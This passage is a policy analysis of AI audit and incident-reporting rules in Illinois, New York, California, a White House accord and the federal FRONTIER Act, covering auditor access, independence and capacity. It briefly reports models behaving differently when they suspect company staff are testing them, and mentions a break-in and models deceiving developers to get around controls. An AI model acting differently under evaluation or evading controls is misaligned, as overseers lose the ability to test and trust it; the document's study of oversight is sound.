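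New York's amended RAISE Act takes the same approach. From January, companies will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes both laws and parts of the EU AI Act as generally relying on developers to assess and disclose their own risks. Neither state requires an outside test of the model or audit of the framework.

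California has since passed two laws that prepare for AI audits but don't require them. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on September 9, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law, which takes effect on January 1, sets up independent verification organisations to assess AI systems and models. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which sponsored it, describes the framework as voluntary. AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reports.

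Under SB 813, a developer could have a verifier check its model, its practices or both, but it would not be required to. The two laws may matter more as preparation, because if California later makes audits compulsory, it will already have a list of auditors and some experience of approving them.

### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Latham & Watkins calls it the first American law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. The audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

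Under the Senate version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a company hires a third party to check whether it complied with the section on frameworks and disclosure. The auditor reports whether the company "substantially complied", describes any important deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The Senate text does not require the auditor to test a model. The signed law may differ in detail.

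An audit could still cover a company's claims about capability. The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. To check compliance, an auditor would have to examine the evidence for a statement such as "this model is below our biological weapons threshold". That evidence could reveal that the company did not test its most capable version.

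The Illinois law lets the auditor see "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted copies of whatever the company published. The company can require the auditor to read them on site without taking notes. The law doesn't mention access to staff or to the models. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors mainly need access to people. He thinks a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none. An auditor in Illinois could argue that interviews are necessary, but would have a stronger case if the law mentioned them.

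Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The company still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the following year. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted version, so they may not see the most sensitive evidence before deciding whether to act.

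A company that skips the audit or doesn't follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The penalty for not following a framework gives companies a reason to keep theirs vague. A company may also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

The law covers internal use through the framework and through quarterly summaries like California's, but its incident rules are narrower. A company has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face break-in wouldn't qualify on that ground. It might qualify as a case of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if it also showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to produce such behaviour.

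### The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on September 29. According to NPR, the companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The reported terms don't specify what the auditor may see, which models it should examine or whether it has to test any. No court can enforce the promise, though a company that breaks it may be embarrassed.

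The federal bill is far more detailed. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, but none appears to have taken place. Keith's *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (2026) reports that Democrats will take over the main committee in January. Unless Congress passes the bill before the session ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

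The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two kinds of check. Large developers would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether they followed their own frameworks. This resembles the Illinois audit, but the auditor would have access to records, staff and systems as well as documents. Very large developers, which the bill defines by revenue and spending on AI, would also need a federally licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, both for models the developer uses internally and for those it releases.

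The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time. The company could redact the public version, but the department could ask for the full one. This would address a weakness of METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which no second reader could examine the evidence Anthropic removed. The verifier would also have to disclose any serious limit on its access.

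The bill treats a model as "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A verifier could therefore agree that a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold and still approve it because the benefits are greater. It could also find that a company followed its framework perfectly but that the framework was inadequate. An Illinois auditor doesn't have to consider whether the framework is adequate.

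The bill doesn't expressly require verifiers to test models. Applicants for a licence would have to describe the benchmarks and methods they plan to use, and the department would set minimum requirements. The department could also order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings or to follow up an incident. Testing therefore seems likely, but how much the law would guarantee depends on rules that nobody has written yet.

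Companies would face penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation, so one that refused access for 90 days could owe $90 million. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomes the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

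Fathom also expects competition to improve verification, because a verifier would lose its licence if its work proved unreliable. But catastrophes are too rare to distinguish good verifiers from bad ones, so a lenient verifier could keep its licence for years. Companies would also choose their own verifiers, who would be immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes. The department would need to check a sample of verifiers' work directly instead of waiting for a failure.

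The bill could also replace the state laws. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would move the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. The Illinois law already allows companies to comply by following a federal rule instead, if that rule is at least as strict and requires outside audits.

### Auditor capacity and the case for compulsory audits

Evaluators who depend on an invitation have trouble getting the access they need. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, according to a standard that several evaluation groups have adopted. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks companies can almost dictate the terms of outside evaluations and wants the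 law to specify how extensive those evaluations must be.

Competition makes it harder for companies to voluntarily give evaluators enough time. A company that gives evaluators a month may launch after a rival that gives them a week. If a law required both to allow a month, neither would gain an advantage by cutting the test short. This may help explain why some developers support audit laws. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive endorsed mandatory third-party reviews.

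The best argument against requiring AI audits by law is that nobody has settled what a good one involves. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but according to Krywko there is no standard for rigorously auditing advanced AI. If lawmakers require audits too early, companies may buy cheap reviews of paperwork that reassure the public without testing much. A legal minimum can also lead companies to offer auditors no more than it requires. By agreement, METR already has wider access at Anthropic than the Illinois text would guarantee an auditor.

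Voluntary inspection has produced strong institutions before. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie describe how it became the first TÜV, one of the organisations that now inspect cars and medical devices. But boiler owners risked losing their own property in an explosion. Much of the harm from an AI model would fall on other people, so developers have less reason to pay for inspections as thorough as the public would want.

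Another objection is that there may be too few auditors to do the checks. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR's research-speed assessment, which covered one threshold at one company, took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. If other checks took as much work, checking four thresholds at each of ten companies once a year would take 1,100 person-weeks, or about 24 people working 46 weeks each. Checking four times a year would take about 96 people.

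That is a small profession, so headcount alone isn't a strong reason to avoid compulsory audits. It is harder to find people who understand virology, hacking or AI research well enough and have no ties to the companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that qualified evaluators will probably have crossed paths with the people they assess. METR discloses that it shares an office building with some AI company staff and that some of its people have close personal relationships with employees of these companies.

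More auditors wouldn't solve every problem with the tests. In August, Transluce reported that models behave differently depending on who they think is using them. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they took the user for an AI company employee. An auditor who tests a model from inside the developer's offices may therefore need to hide the location from the model.

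Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund to finance assessments and keep assessors independent. Each large developer would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year for a company spending $19 billion to $100 billion. The fund, not the developer, would choose and pay the assessors. Brundage and colleagues expect an audit at their second assurance level to cost $1 million or more, so even the lower contribution could pay for several. Assessors would also rotate between companies so that they don't become too attached to one.

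On balance, the case for compulsory audits is stronger, mainly because only a law can give auditors access to a model its developer doesn't want to show them. Uncertainty about methods is a good reason to keep detailed test procedures out of statutes and to phase in the requirement, as Illinois has done, but not to let companies decide whether a check takes place.

### Which stages each instrument reaches

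The laws differ most in how they treat training and internal use, which a duty that begins at release can't reach.

Later changes to a model raise another problem, because Illinois lets each developer define in its own framework which changes are substantial enough to require a new report. Under the federal bill, the Commerce Department would set the criteria. An emergency order would also normally cover versions made by further training the suspended model.

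The laws treat open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, much like other models at release. The EU's exemptions for open-source models don't apply to those with systemic risk. The FRONTIER Act lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a substantial modification, which would require a new risk assessment.

In the table, "self" means the developer assesses or reports on itself, and "outside" means someone independent has to check. For Illinois, "outside" means a compliance audit starting in 2028, not a test of the model.

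| Instrument | Training | Internal use | Release | Later modification by the developer | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Self, for models meant for the EU market | Limited | Self, and the AI Office may test | Self, and the AI Office may test | Yes, if they have systemic risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Self, with lighter tests | Limited | Outside, unless exempt | Self, with outside tests in some cases | Yes, if they have systemic risk |
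| California, SB 53 | Security of weights only | Self | Self | Self, if substantial | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Security of weights only | Self | Self | Self, if substantial | Yes |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Security of weights only | Outside | Outside | Outside, if substantial | Yes |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| White House accord | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
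| FRONTIER Act, if passed | Partly, and the government could suspend it | Outside | Outside | Outside, if substantial | Yes, with a new assessment when the developer releases the weights |
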